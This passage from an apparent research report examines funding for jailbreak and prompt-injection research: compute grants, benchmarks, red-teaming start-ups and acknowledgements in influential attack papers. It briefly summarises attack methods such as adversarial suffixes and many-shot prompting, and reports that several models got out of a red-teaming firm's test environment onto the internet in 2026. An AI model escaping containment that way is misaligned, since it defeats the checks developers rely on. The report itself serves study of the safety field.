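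Researchers who used the cluster often had other support too. Open Philanthropy gave $45,000 for Stephen Casper's project on latent adversarial training, and CAIS separately provided computing for Casper's work on the same subject. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) credits the cluster, a Schmidt Sciences grant and Apple.

### Who paid for the cluster, and who can use it

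Most of CAIS's known funding came from Open Philanthropy, as general support that CAIS could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* announced a grant of $5,160,000, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* announced another of $4,025,729. Later in 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended a final "exit grant" of $1,866,559, meant to cover about a year of operations. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of tax filings, lists another $2.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit.

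The cluster cost $2.8 million in 2023, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which also draws on tax filings. Open Philanthropy's three grants totaled about $11.1 million, enough to cover that cost. Adding the cluster's value to those grants would probably count some of the same money twice.

Access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster has narrowed. The application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was meant mainly for professors and is now closed. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. The cluster probably still runs, since the CAIS home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, still featured it in November 2026. It is unclear how many outsiders use it now.

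### What the time is worth

The market value of a year on the cluster is the number of processors, times the hours in a year, times the share of those hours in use, times the hourly price. Running all year, 256 processors supply 2,242,560 processor-hours (256 × 8,760). The shares of hours in use below are guesses.

| Estimate | Share in use | Price per hour | Value per year | A quarter of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
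| Low | 50% | $1.25 | $1.4 million | $0.35 million |
| Middle | 70% | $2.00 | $3.1 million | $0.78 million |
| High | 90% | $2.99 | $6.0 million | $1.5 million |

The low price is CAIS's 2023 spending divided by a full year of processor-hours. The high price is Lambda's January 2026 list price for an H100, which is high for an older processor. The middle price is a guess between the two. It gives a total close to CAIS's actual spending, although that spending also covered staff.

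On the middle estimate, attack research received computing worth about $780,000 a year, compared with $666,000 in identified Open Philanthropy grants over the whole period. This assumes that attack papers used as much computing as the others, which is doubtful because testing a jailbreak takes far less computing than training a model. CAIS reported 36 papers finished or under review for 2023. Divided among them, the middle estimate for all computing comes to about $78,000 per paper, more than 13 times the processor costs of the two-student paper.

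### Computing attached to a grant

Besides money, Schmidt Sciences gave its grantees access to CAIS computing and OpenAI's models, according to its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). One of the 27 projects, Bo Li's, is clearly attack research. Li plans to build a virtual environment where red-teaming algorithms test AI agents, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. Li also wants to find out how much access to a model each kind of test requires. Kang's project is a capability test, since it measures how well agents can hack.

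In another call, listed by the grants directory Granted AI, Schmidt Sciences let applicants ask for either money for computing or time on its own machines. Using a funder's machines means a small group doesn't have to find a supplier, but money lets it choose the hardware and keep working if the funder's machines are busy.

Open Philanthropy sometimes paid for one laboratory's computing directly. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022) lists $1,443,540 over three years for a cluster serving Jacob Steinhardt's group at UC Berkeley and a neighbouring research centre. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists a further $2,587,634, granted in May 2025, soon after those three years ended, for the group to buy another three years of computing. At $2.99 an hour for each H100, that would rent about 33 of them continuously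 for three years. The grant covers AI safety research generally, so it doesn't belong in a total for attack research.

The UK's Alignment Project also pays for computing, but the UK AI Security Institute gives no separate figure for cloud time.

### Public supercomputers

Canada is the clearest example of a government supplying both funding and computing power for jailbreak research. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) studies attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme funded it, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada supplied the computing power. The researchers attacked only open-weight models, which they could run on the same public computers as the attackers.

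Britain offers much more computing power, but on terms that don't suit a small jailbreak project. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* provides between 50,000 and 1.4 million processor-hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, but no cash. The minimum is 26 times what the two-student paper needs. At $2.99 an hour, the maximum would be worth about $4.2 million, more than the middle estimate for a year of the CAIS cluster. The call's priorities include fusion, medicine and materials, but not AI safety.

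British safety researchers can also get computing power through UK AISI. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit Geodesic Research, says the work was possible only because the institute granted access to the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Geodesic also used free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving supports the group. The paper is about training models rather than attacking them, but jailbreak researchers could need the same help.

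The US equivalent is the National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives researchers free use of computers and software. UCR Research Computing's *KB008*, a guide last updated in February 2026, lists hundreds of H100 or A100 GPUs for large training jobs, and credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also describes small start-up allocations for testing code and running benchmarks. These allocations suit a first jailbreak paper much better than Isambard-AI's minimum.

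### Shared tests and software

A common test set gives researchers the same forbidden requests and, ideally, the same way of deciding whether an attack worked. Without a shared method, the same attack could look excellent or poor depending on the judge. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 replies, then compared six automatic judges with those labels. GPT-4 identified 93% of the real jailbreaks, while a smaller classifier identified only 26%.

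| Tool | What it standardises | Who maintains it | Who pays for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests, attack methods and grading | CAIS | No dedicated funder known |
| JailbreakBench | 100 requests, grading, and a public collection of attack prompts | University researchers | No dedicated funder known |
| Inspect | The software for running and scoring a test | UK AISI | British taxpayers |

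*HarmBench*, released in February 2024, compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. CAIS says the US and UK institutes relied on it when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. JailbreakBench is smaller, with ten requests in each of ten categories. Inspect, which UK AISI released in 2024, is software for giving a model tasks and scoring the results, and other people add the tests. AgentHarm and the US version of AgentDojo run on it.

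Without these tools, the two-student paper would cost roughly $75,600 instead of $64,181. This assumes the students would need an hour to write each of the 200 requests and 40 hours to program each of the five attack methods. Those 400 hours would cost about $11,400 at the rate estimated earlier for the Santa Cruz students. Both time estimates are guesses, but the saving recurs with every paper that reuses the work.

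Ehghaghi and colleagues used requests from both HarmBench and JailbreakBench but chose their own judge, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those in older papers. They also found that breaking the same model took up to about five times as much computation for some categories of harm as for others, so a benchmark's mix of requests can affect how safe a model looks.

### Depending on a few providers

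Free resources influence what researchers study. Access to a computing cluster lowers the cost of work on open-weight models, and company credits lower the cost of work on closed ones. Ready-made lists of forbidden requests make it easier to write another paper about chatbots than one about prompt injection, which requires simulated emails, websites and tools.

The Schmidt Sciences rule concentrates decisions further, because a professor whose proposal Schmidt rejects can get neither the grant nor new access to the CAIS cluster. This rations scarce computing power efficiently, since each project has already been reviewed, but rejected applicants don't get a second review.

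Open Philanthropy's exit grant was due to run out around late 2024, and by September 2025 CAIS had closed its computing cluster to most new applicants. The end of the grant may be connected to the closure, though demand had also grown and CAIS had already cited limited capacity. Steinhardt's group, by contrast, received a larger grant after its first one. A laboratory that can't replace lost support has to shrink its experiments or move to methods that need only queries.

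Software remains usable after a processor rental ends, but it goes out of date. According to SourcePulse's *HarmBench by centerforaisafety*, a 2026 snapshot from a site that tracks open-source projects, HarmBench's code last changed a year earlier and its maintainers are inactive. People were still reporting problems with it, and Ehghaghi and colleagues were using its requests in June 2026. One engineer working quarter-time could probably keep it current. If a full-time engineer costs $250,000 a year, that would cost $62,500 a year, slightly less than the two-student paper.

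## What did venture investors pay for?

Venture investors funded companies that sell protection against attacks on AI, and research is only one of those companies' expenses. Gray Swan, Alice and HiddenLayer together raised $280 million between late May and early September 2026, nearly 80% more than Coefficient Giving awarded for all technical safety research in 2025. Only a small part of the companies' attack research is public.

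### What the companies sell

AI developers hire red-teaming firms to attack a model before its release. Alice's researchers write malicious prompts and set tasks for agents, looking for jailbreaks, prompt injections and behaviour the developer didn't intend, according to *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026). Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, puts models through extreme scenarios in closed environments. CTech's examples include getting past antivirus software and carrying out attacks without human help. Much of Irregular's work therefore tests hacking ability and involves no jailbreak.

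Other customers buy software that attacks their own systems automatically. A bank that has built a customer-service agent on another company's model can run Gray Swan's Shade or a tool from the start-up Promptfoo every time its programmers change the code. Lakera, based in Zurich and San Francisco, sold a similar product that ranked the weaknesses it found by severity.

Vendors earn money from filters for as long as the customer's system runs. Gray Swan's Cygnal and Lakera's Guard check what goes into and out of a model and block whatever breaks the customer's rules. Lakera claimed that Guard detected more than 98% of attacks, raised false alarms less than 0.5% of the time and responded in under 50 milliseconds, according to CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera in push for enterprise AI*.

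Even a filter that meets those figures can annoy many users. Suppose it performs exactly at Lakera's limits on a million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. It stops 98 attacks and blocks about 5,000 harmless messages, or 51 for every attack it stops. A business may therefore pay more for fewer false alarms than for protection against one more kind of jailbreak, and a company selling filters has good reason to spend its research budget on reducing false alarms.

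The attack side of the business supplies data to the defence side. Gray Swan uses more than a million attack records from its Arena contests to train both Shade and Cygnal. Gandalf, Lakera's equivalent of Arena, had generated more than 80 million attack patterns by September 2025, when Lakera agreed to be sold.

### Six funding histories

Wing Venture Capital and Madrona led Gray Swan's $40 million round in May 2026. Gray Swan reported more than 20 customers in its own announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). It planned to spend the money on sales, closer work with AI developers and a larger team.

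Alice raised $140 million in August 2026 in a round led by Apax Digital Funds, which brought its total funding to $280 million. The company had spent years cataloguing harmful material on the internet under its old name, ActiveFence, so much of the earlier $140 million probably paid for work unrelated to language models. Chief executive Noam Schwartz told Bloomberg that the round valued Alice at close to $1 billion, but two Israeli newspapers put the value at $700 million to $800 million.

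HiddenLayer raised $50 million in 2023. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, was one of the two lead investors, according to Shearman & Sterling (2023), the law firm that advised HiddenLayer. M12 also took part in the $100 million round that HiddenLayer (2026) announced in September.

Customers came slowly. HiddenLayer once told potential investors that it hoped to reach $10 million in annualised revenue in late 2024 and triple that within another year, according to The Information's *For Startups Safeguarding AI Models, Revenue Remains Modest*. By September 2026, its recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year to tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M*. That implies revenue of less than $10 million a year earlier, so HiddenLayer had apparently still not reached its 2024 target in the second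 half of 2025.

Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million. CTech reports that the money came from two rounds a few weeks apart. A source close to the deal put the company's value at $450 million (Brandom, 2025, *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*). A year later, Irregular was still negotiating a new round at a $1.5 billion valuation, led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital, and the terms could change (Globes, 2026, *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*).

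Haize Labs was much smaller. Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a profile on a recruitment site, lists a reported $1.05 million from individual investors and a reported $12.5 million round in 2024 led by the venture firm General Catalyst. Lakera had raised about $31 million before its sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025).

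| Company | Known money raised | Reported value of the company | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $280 million | $700 million to $1 billion (2026) | Chief executive and press reports |
| HiddenLayer | At least $150 million | None found | |
| Irregular | $80 million | $450 million (2025); $1.5 billion under negotiation (2026) | Unnamed source; press report |
| Gray Swan | At least $40 million | None found | |
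| Lakera | About $31 million | About $300 million (2025) | Analyst's figure for its sale |
| Haize Labs | About $13.6 million | $100 million (2024) | Press report |

### Security companies go shopping

Large security companies bought many of these start-ups in 2024 and 2025. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases in 18 months, and its figures add up to about $2.5 billion. Four of the eight companies had a strong interest in attacks on models or defences against them.

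| Start-up | Buyer | Forrester's figure | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | No price in the buyer's completion announcement |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million | Forrester labels it an estimate |
| Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million | Check Point disclosed no terms |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | May come from F5, but Forrester gives no source |

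Palo Alto Networks (2025) gave no price when it announced that July that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI, though many articles repeat $650 million as a fact. Forrester's list can also give exact prices that the buyer may not have disclosed. It gives $260 million for CrowdStrike's purchase of Pangea, which had run a prompt injection contest that spring, but SiliconANGLE attributes that number to a *Wall Street Journal* report.

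The buyers wanted products they could add to the software their customers already had. Palo Alto Networks, for example, included Protect AI's automated red teaming and model scanning in a larger package that also protects AI systems while they run. Forrester says the buyers were also competing for specialists and didn't want to be the only big security company with nothing to offer on AI.

In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Promptfoo had raised $23.4 million in total, as SecurityWeek's *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million for AI Security Platform* reported before the sale. Promptfoo said a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies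 that create and manage AI agents. After the sale, a business that used Promptfoo to check a model from one of OpenAI's rivals would be relying on a tool owned by OpenAI.

Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys small software businesses and adds AI to them, announced its purchase of Haize Labs on September 17, 2026. Haize had tested systems for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026). Its staff will now work on AI for Beacon's 45 companies, whose customers include campgrounds and construction firms, according to Dina's *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'* (2026). They will still do red teaming, but probably more to find mistakes in products such as booking systems than to test whether leading models reveal how to make weapons.

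The price Beacon paid for Haize is secret, so the sale may have been a success or a rescue. General Catalyst had led Haize's 2024 round. It also led the $225 million round that Beacon raised three months before the purchase, according to Dina (2026), in *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*. Because General Catalyst had invested in both companies, even a published price would have been weaker evidence of what an outside buyer thought Haize was worth.

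### Why neither figure is research spending

A company can keep the cash from a funding round for years and spend it on anything its business needs. HiddenLayer planned to spend its first large round on more staff, more sales work and its product. With its second, it announced a new head of revenue and plans to expand in Europe.

Much of the venture money from 2025 could still be unspent. Irregular, for example, had raised $80 million and had 50 employees in September 2026. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, which is a guess, wages would come to $12.5 million a year, and the $80 million would cover them for more than six years. Computing and office costs would shorten that, but Irregular also earns "millions" a year from customers (Irregular, 2025).

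A purchase price is an even worse measure of research spending because it goes to shareholders. If Forrester's figure of $300 million for Lakera is right, Check Point paid almost ten times the $31 million that investors had put in. The difference of about $269 million rewarded founders, investors and any staff who held shares for work Lakera had already done on a much smaller budget. Adding the sale price to the investment would make the total even less meaningful.

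A sale can lead to more research. Check Point said Lakera would become the foundation of a global centre for AI security, meant to speed up research and development across its products. Spending on the centre would belong in an estimate of research costs, but it will come out of Check Point's annual budget, and outsiders can't separate it from the company's other product development.

### What outsiders can read

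Published work at Gray Swan, HiddenLayer and Irregular gives a rough idea of how much open attack research the investment has produced.

Gray Swan has the strongest research record. It released AgentHarm with the British government's institute, and its staff helped write papers on the large agent contest of spring 2025 and the prompt injection contest later that year. The $40 million round in 2026 came after all of this testing, so it can't have paid for the contests. Sponsors supplied much of the contest money, and earlier investors may have paid for some of the staff time.

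Gray Swan keeps most of the attacks private, including all but 95 from the late 2025 contest. It has a commercial reason to do so as well as a safety one, since a competitor could use the attacks to train its own filter.

HiddenLayer says it has 39 granted patents and 65 pending ones for detecting attacks, protecting models and analyzing threats. A patent publishes a method but lets its owner stop other people from using it. Other researchers can make more use of HiddenLayer's classification of prompt attacks and the dozens of vulnerabilities it says it has found in models and related software. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much of the work concerned language models.

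Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists a paper with the RAND Corporation on preventing the theft of model weights and a white paper with Anthropic on keeping data confidential while a model processes it. The company also supplied the platform for some of Google DeepMind's research on AI-assisted hacking. These three projects are open research, and some of it may matter a great deal for security, but none of them is about jailbreaks.

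Staff numbers don't help much. Irregular's 50 employees include managers and engineers as well as researchers, in unknown proportions. Simplify lists Haize Labs at 11 to 50 people, which is too wide a range to support an estimate.

On this evidence, venture money has funded little public attack research per dollar. Grants have funded more, as expected, because university groups have to publish, while companies need something to sell. The private work may still protect people. If Gray Swan finds a serious jailbreak before a model is released and the developer fixes it, users benefit even if the work is never published.

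### From the laboratory to the company

Gray Swan came out of Carnegie Mellon University, where its founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, had spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. Kolter's team also wrote the 2023 paper on adversarial suffixes, which the university describes as a way to automatically assess the safety of language models. Gray Swan now sells automated attacks as a service.

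Open Philanthropy had earlier awarded $330,000 for robustness research at Carnegie Mellon by Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders. The grant was less than 1% of what Gray Swan raised in May 2026, and it gave Open Philanthropy no share of the company. Donors and taxpayers often pay for the years researchers spend learning a subject, before there is a product for investors to fund.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also co-founded Gray Swan and later chose to divest. Bo Li, co-founder of Virtue AI, also has a Schmidt Sciences grant for red-teaming research. Having both a grant and a company can help a professor put research to use faster, but it also creates a financial reason to keep the best attacks out of the published paper.

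Other founders came from elsewhere. Lakera's had worked on AI at Google and Meta, and Haize's were recent Harvard graduates.

### Testing the customer's product

Red-teaming firms get much of their prestige from the companies whose models they try to break. Gray Swan names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, and Alice names Anthropic, Google and Cohere. HiddenLayer says it helps protect a leading model provider with more than 700 million weekly users, but doesn't name it.

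A developer that pays for a test usually wants to know the truth, because it has to deal with the consequences if criminals find a flaw first. The public has a harder time learning the truth. Gray Swan's work appears in 11 recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, but the developer writes the card, decides how much detail to include, and can hire a different firm next time.

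Confidentiality makes the results difficult to check. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes using models without their guardrails, and that the screened participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Schwartz wouldn't tell Bloomberg which models Alice had tested. Secrecy is reasonable while a model is unreleased or a flaw is unfixed, but if it has no end date, customers may never learn that a product they use failed badly in testing.

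The firms present their closeness to developers as evidence of quality. Link writes that no other AI security company has the same access and trust across the leading developers, and one of Gray Swan's new investors called its place in those developers' safety process a standard that other businesses now want. This closeness shows that demanding customers value the work, but not that Gray Swan could publish a finding one of them wanted to keep quiet.

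Serving several rivals gives a firm some protection, since losing one customer wouldn't ruin it. Its reputation should help too, because a tester that misses an obvious jailbreak will look incompetent after the model's release, though Irregular's experience in 2026 suggests that reputation is a weak discipline. Between July and September, several of its customers announced that their models had got out of its testing environment and onto the internet. Irregular accepted part of the blame, citing its own misconfigured internet connection and a problem with the set-up of its customers' software. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the publicity had done no damage and that its work with the major developers had grown. By then, investors were discussing a price more than three times the previous year's.

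Some investors have business interests beyond the return on their shares. Microsoft invests in HiddenLayer through its venture fund, M12, and sells AI products that HiddenLayer's customers may want tested. The data company Snowflake invested in Gray Swan and offers Gray Swan's protection to its own customers. SentinelOne bought a stake in Alice, according to press reports, and sells security products to many of Alice's customers.

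The clearest personal conflict of interest involves Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist. Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and leads its safety committee, which can halt the release of a model. Under agreements reached in 2025, Kolter may attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board as an observer, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer, so Gray Swan could lose some goodwill if the committee delayed one of OpenAI's models. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted report on OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which could be useful to another firm that tests models, such as Gray Swan.

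OpenAI described Kolter as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser when Kolter joined the board. This disclosure lets outsiders judge the conflict, but no public rule appears to require Kolter to step aside from decisions involving Gray Swan's work. The OpenAI Foundation did announce a recusal for Paul Christiano, who joined the board in September 2026, because of Christiano's position as a senior technical adviser. A similar rule for Kolter would keep an expert on attacks in charge of the committee while excluding Kolter from decisions about Gray Swan's contracts and test results.

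## Who paid for the best-known jailbreak papers?

Researchers behind the best-known jailbreak papers credited government agencies more often than safety philanthropies. In a sample of 12 publications from 2023 to 2026, they credited a defence or science agency in five and a safety philanthropy, or a safety nonprofit's computers, in three. Three others came from AI developers. Safety funders seem to have joined research that governments were already paying for, but they joined early, and acknowledgements understate how much they gave.

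### Choosing the papers

Seven of the papers are in the sample because later researchers reused their attacks, defences or tests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the automated search for adversarial suffixes. Chao and colleagues compared this search with their own method, which needed less computation. Two shared tests of chatbot jailbreaks, *HarmBench* and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), then included both methods. In 2023, Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland tested a text filter that became a standard defence to try attacks against.

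*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) combined an attack from *Jailbroken* with a new one that relies on very long prompts. The seventh paper is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the ETH Zurich test of prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* both built on it in 2026.

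Reuse is a rough substitute for a citation count. It agrees with one published ranking, Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2024 Paper* (2026), which puts HarmBench seventh among the 2024 papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

The other five papers are in the sample for different reasons. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, are prominent examples of work by AI developers' own staff. The three publications from 2026 are too new to judge by reuse, so they illustrate three kinds of sponsor: a government, a security company and an AI developer. The sample therefore can't show what share of all jailbreak research each kind of sponsor paid for.

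In the table, "staff" means authors listed the organisation as their employer or affiliation, and a dash means no known support of that kind. "None in main text" means the main text names no funder, but researchers sometimes name their funders in a footnote or an appendix.

| Paper | Year | Safety philanthropy or nonprofit | Government | Company | Computing gift | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
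| Zou and colleagues | 2023 | Center for AI Safety (staff) | DARPA, US Air Force, US Army, NSF | Google DeepMind, Bosch (staff) | Center for AI Safety | Funding statement |
| Wei and colleagues | 2023 | – | NSF | Google, Meta, C3.ai | – | Funding statement |
| Chao and colleagues | 2023 | – | – | – | – | None in main text |
| Goldstein's group | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | DARPA | – | – | Funding statement |
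| *HarmBench* | 2024 | Center for AI Safety (staff) | – | Microsoft (staff) | – | None in main text |
| *JailbreakBench* | 2024 | Open Philanthropy | US Army, NSF, Swiss defence ministry | Google, Amazon | – | Funding statement |
| *AgentDojo* | 2024 | – | Swiss defence ministry, Swiss National Science Foundation | – | – | Funding statement |
| Anil and colleagues | 2024 | – | – | Anthropic (staff) | – | Employer |
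| Nasr and colleagues | 2025 | MATS (staff) | – | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (staff) | – | None in main text |
| *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* | 2026 | – | Canadian AI Safety Institute | – | Digital Research Alliance of Canada | Funding statement |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 2026 | – | – | Gray Swan (staff) | – | Employer |
| OpenAI's *GPT-Red* | 2026 | – | – | OpenAI (staff) | – | Employer |

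### Old government awards

All six publications with a known funding statement had government support, and three of them also had support from a safety philanthropy or nonprofit.

Much of the American money came from awards made before ChatGPT's release. US award numbers usually include a fiscal year, and the three that Zou and colleagues list indicate 2015, 2019 and 2021. Their 2021 award came from the Army's part of the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. *Jailbroken* lists three National Science Foundation awards, with numbers from 2020 and 2021.

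The agencies chose these awards before the chatbots existed, so they can't have meant to fund attacks on them. A funder that wants work on problems that haven't emerged yet might do better to support researchers broadly, as these agencies did, than to write a narrow call for proposals.

The pattern is the same in Switzerland, on a smaller scale. Edoardo Debenedetti of ETH Zurich had support from armasuisse, the Swiss defence ministry's procurement and technology agency, when he worked on two well-known benchmarks, *JailbreakBench* for jailbreaks and *AgentDojo* for prompt injections. The agency's name appears on both because it was supporting him.

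### Where safety money appears

The Center for AI Safety gave Zou and colleagues the computing power for many of their experiments. Their suffix search needed a lot of it. In the *JailbreakBench* tests on Vicuna, the search used an average of 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens per request, about 1,400 times as many tokens as the method of Chao and colleagues. Wei and colleagues needed much less computing power because they wrote their attacks largely by hand or with help from a language model.

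Open Philanthropy supported *JailbreakBench* indirectly, through an AI fellowship for Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the paper's 12 authors, who also held a fellowship from Google. Open Philanthropy's fellowship funded a researcher's development, and nothing in the acknowledgement suggests that the foundation asked for a jailbreak benchmark. The $666,000 in attack grants identified earlier doesn't include this fellowship.

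Goldstein's group credited Open Philanthropy too, but none of the three papers reveals how much safety money it used.

### Companies as funders and employers

Eric Wong, another *JailbreakBench* author, had an Amazon Research Award called "Adversarial Manipulation of Prompting Interfaces", the most direct reference to attacks on language models in these funding statements. Amazon also funded co-author Alexander Robey's fellowship in trustworthy AI. The *Jailbroken* team had a Google award, a Meta doctoral fellowship and a grant from an institute backed by the software company C3.ai.

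Companies contributed more by employing researchers. At least six of the 12 publications had an author who worked for a company, and staff at AI developers wrote or led three. *The Attacker Moves Second* had 14 authors, nine of whom were at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Another, Sander Schulhoff, listed affiliations with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and HackAPrompt, a contest organiser.

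Hiring explains part of the growth in company research. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked at Google DeepMind when they helped write the 2023 suffix paper. By the time of *The Attacker Moves Second*, Carlini had moved to Anthropic and Nasr to OpenAI. The three companies are partly competing for the same few people, so counting papers by employer makes their attack research look more separate than it is.

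A company paper can cost a lot in salaries that don't appear in a list of grants. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* has 34 authors. If they spent an average of one month each on it, at $250,000 a year per person, their time cost about $708,000. The month and the $250,000 are guesses, but with those numbers this paper cost more than all the Open Philanthropy attack grants identified earlier.

### What access made possible

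Anthropic's staff could also run experiments that outsiders couldn't. Anil and colleagues attacked several sizes of Claude 2.0 and measured how the attack's strength changed during training. They found that after ordinary safety training the attack needed a longer prompt, but a long enough prompt still worked. A university group with an account could have discovered the attack but couldn't have measured how the company's training changed it.

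Even Anthropic's researchers had limited access to their rivals' models. They left Google DeepMind's models out of one comparison because Google didn't supply the probabilities the test needed.

Wei and colleagues worked from outside the companies and could test GPT-4 and Claude only through the companies' interfaces, so they could confirm their explanation of why jailbreaks work only indirectly. They tried all their attacks on 32 harmful requests, but because of the cost of queries and of labelling the replies, they tried only the best ones on a larger set of 317.

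None of the funding statements in *Jailbroken*, *JailbreakBench*, *AgentDojo* and the suffix paper lists free queries or early access from an AI developer, though several of the teams shared their findings with developers before publication. The formal access programmes may have helped with other papers, but these four became influential without acknowledged help from them.

Outsiders can still do a good deal of testing by paying for ordinary access. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tested 13 models from six providers through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models.

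### What acknowledgements leave out

*HarmBench* probably received more safety money than any other paper in the sample, but its main text has no acknowledgements. Seven of its 12 authors listed the Center for AI Safety as an affiliation, and the center's known funding came mostly from Open Philanthropy as general support. If those seven each spent three months on the project, at the same guessed cost of $250,000 per person per year, their time cost about $437,500.

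Some of the computing cost much less. The researchers trained HarmBench's new defence in 16 hours on eight A100 processors. Those 128 processor-hours would cost less than $400 at the price used in the two-student budget. The paper's main comparison of attacks must have taken far more processor time, but its largest expense was still probably people.

Papers can also leave out support for a whole laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Jailbroken*, had the computing cluster that Good Ventures paid for. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the suffix paper, had Open Philanthropy's robustness grant. Neither paper acknowledges this money. The researchers may have paid for the work entirely from other sources, but the safety grants still helped keep their laboratories running.

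The opposite error is to give every named funder equal weight. The *JailbreakBench* acknowledgements link eight of the 12 authors to seven funders, including the Sloan Foundation, which supports science generally, but give no amounts. Counting each funder once would treat a fellowship that covered a year of someone's salary the same as a grant that paid for a few weeks of work.

Some of the 12 papers also share authors, so they are less independent than they look. Chao and all five of his co-authors later helped write *JailbreakBench*, which lists the US Army, the National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and Amazon among its supporters. If the same funders had paid for the earlier paper, the number of papers with funding from a defence or science agency would rise from five to six, and the number with safety money would stay at three. Florian Tramèr worked on *JailbreakBench*, *AgentDojo*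 and *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the funding of one ETH Zurich group affects a quarter of the sample.

Famous papers are also unusual because their authors tend to work at well-connected universities or large companies, where foundations and recruiters look first. Computing from the Center for AI Safety and grants from Open Philanthropy are therefore probably more common in this sample than among the thousands of less-known papers on attacking AI systems. Correcting for that would make safety money look even less important to the field as a whole, though counting unacknowledged salaries and general support would have the opposite effect.

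### Did safety money come first?

The earliest jailbreaks of ChatGPT needed no funder. According to Wei and colleagues, users wrote them for fun or out of curiosity and shared them on social media as soon as the chatbot came out. In the *JailbreakBench* tests, one amateur attack, the most popular template from a public website, succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 80% for the suffix search and 69% for the method of Chao and colleagues. But it failed every time on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was popular.

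Academic jailbreak and red-teaming research took off in 2023, and government awards supported much of it from the beginning. AI safety funders were involved almost as early. The Center for AI Safety opened its compute cluster in February 2023, and Zou and colleagues published the suffix attack that July. Open Philanthropy joined an existing field, but it had been paying some of the same researchers for robustness work since before ChatGPT came out and chatbots became the main target.

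In at least one case, safety funding came after the research. Debenedetti and colleagues credited only Swiss public funders for *AgentDojo*, which later won a SafeBench prize funded by Schmidt Sciences.

The suffix paper is the most likely to have depended on a safety organisation, since its authors thank the Center for AI Safety for computing they needed. But they also had three federal awards, and they described their method as a fairly simple extension of earlier ones that any dedicated team would eventually have found. The free computing probably made the experiments larger and the result earlier, but someone would likely have found the attack without it.

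## Did safety funders justify the work as alignment or as misuse prevention?

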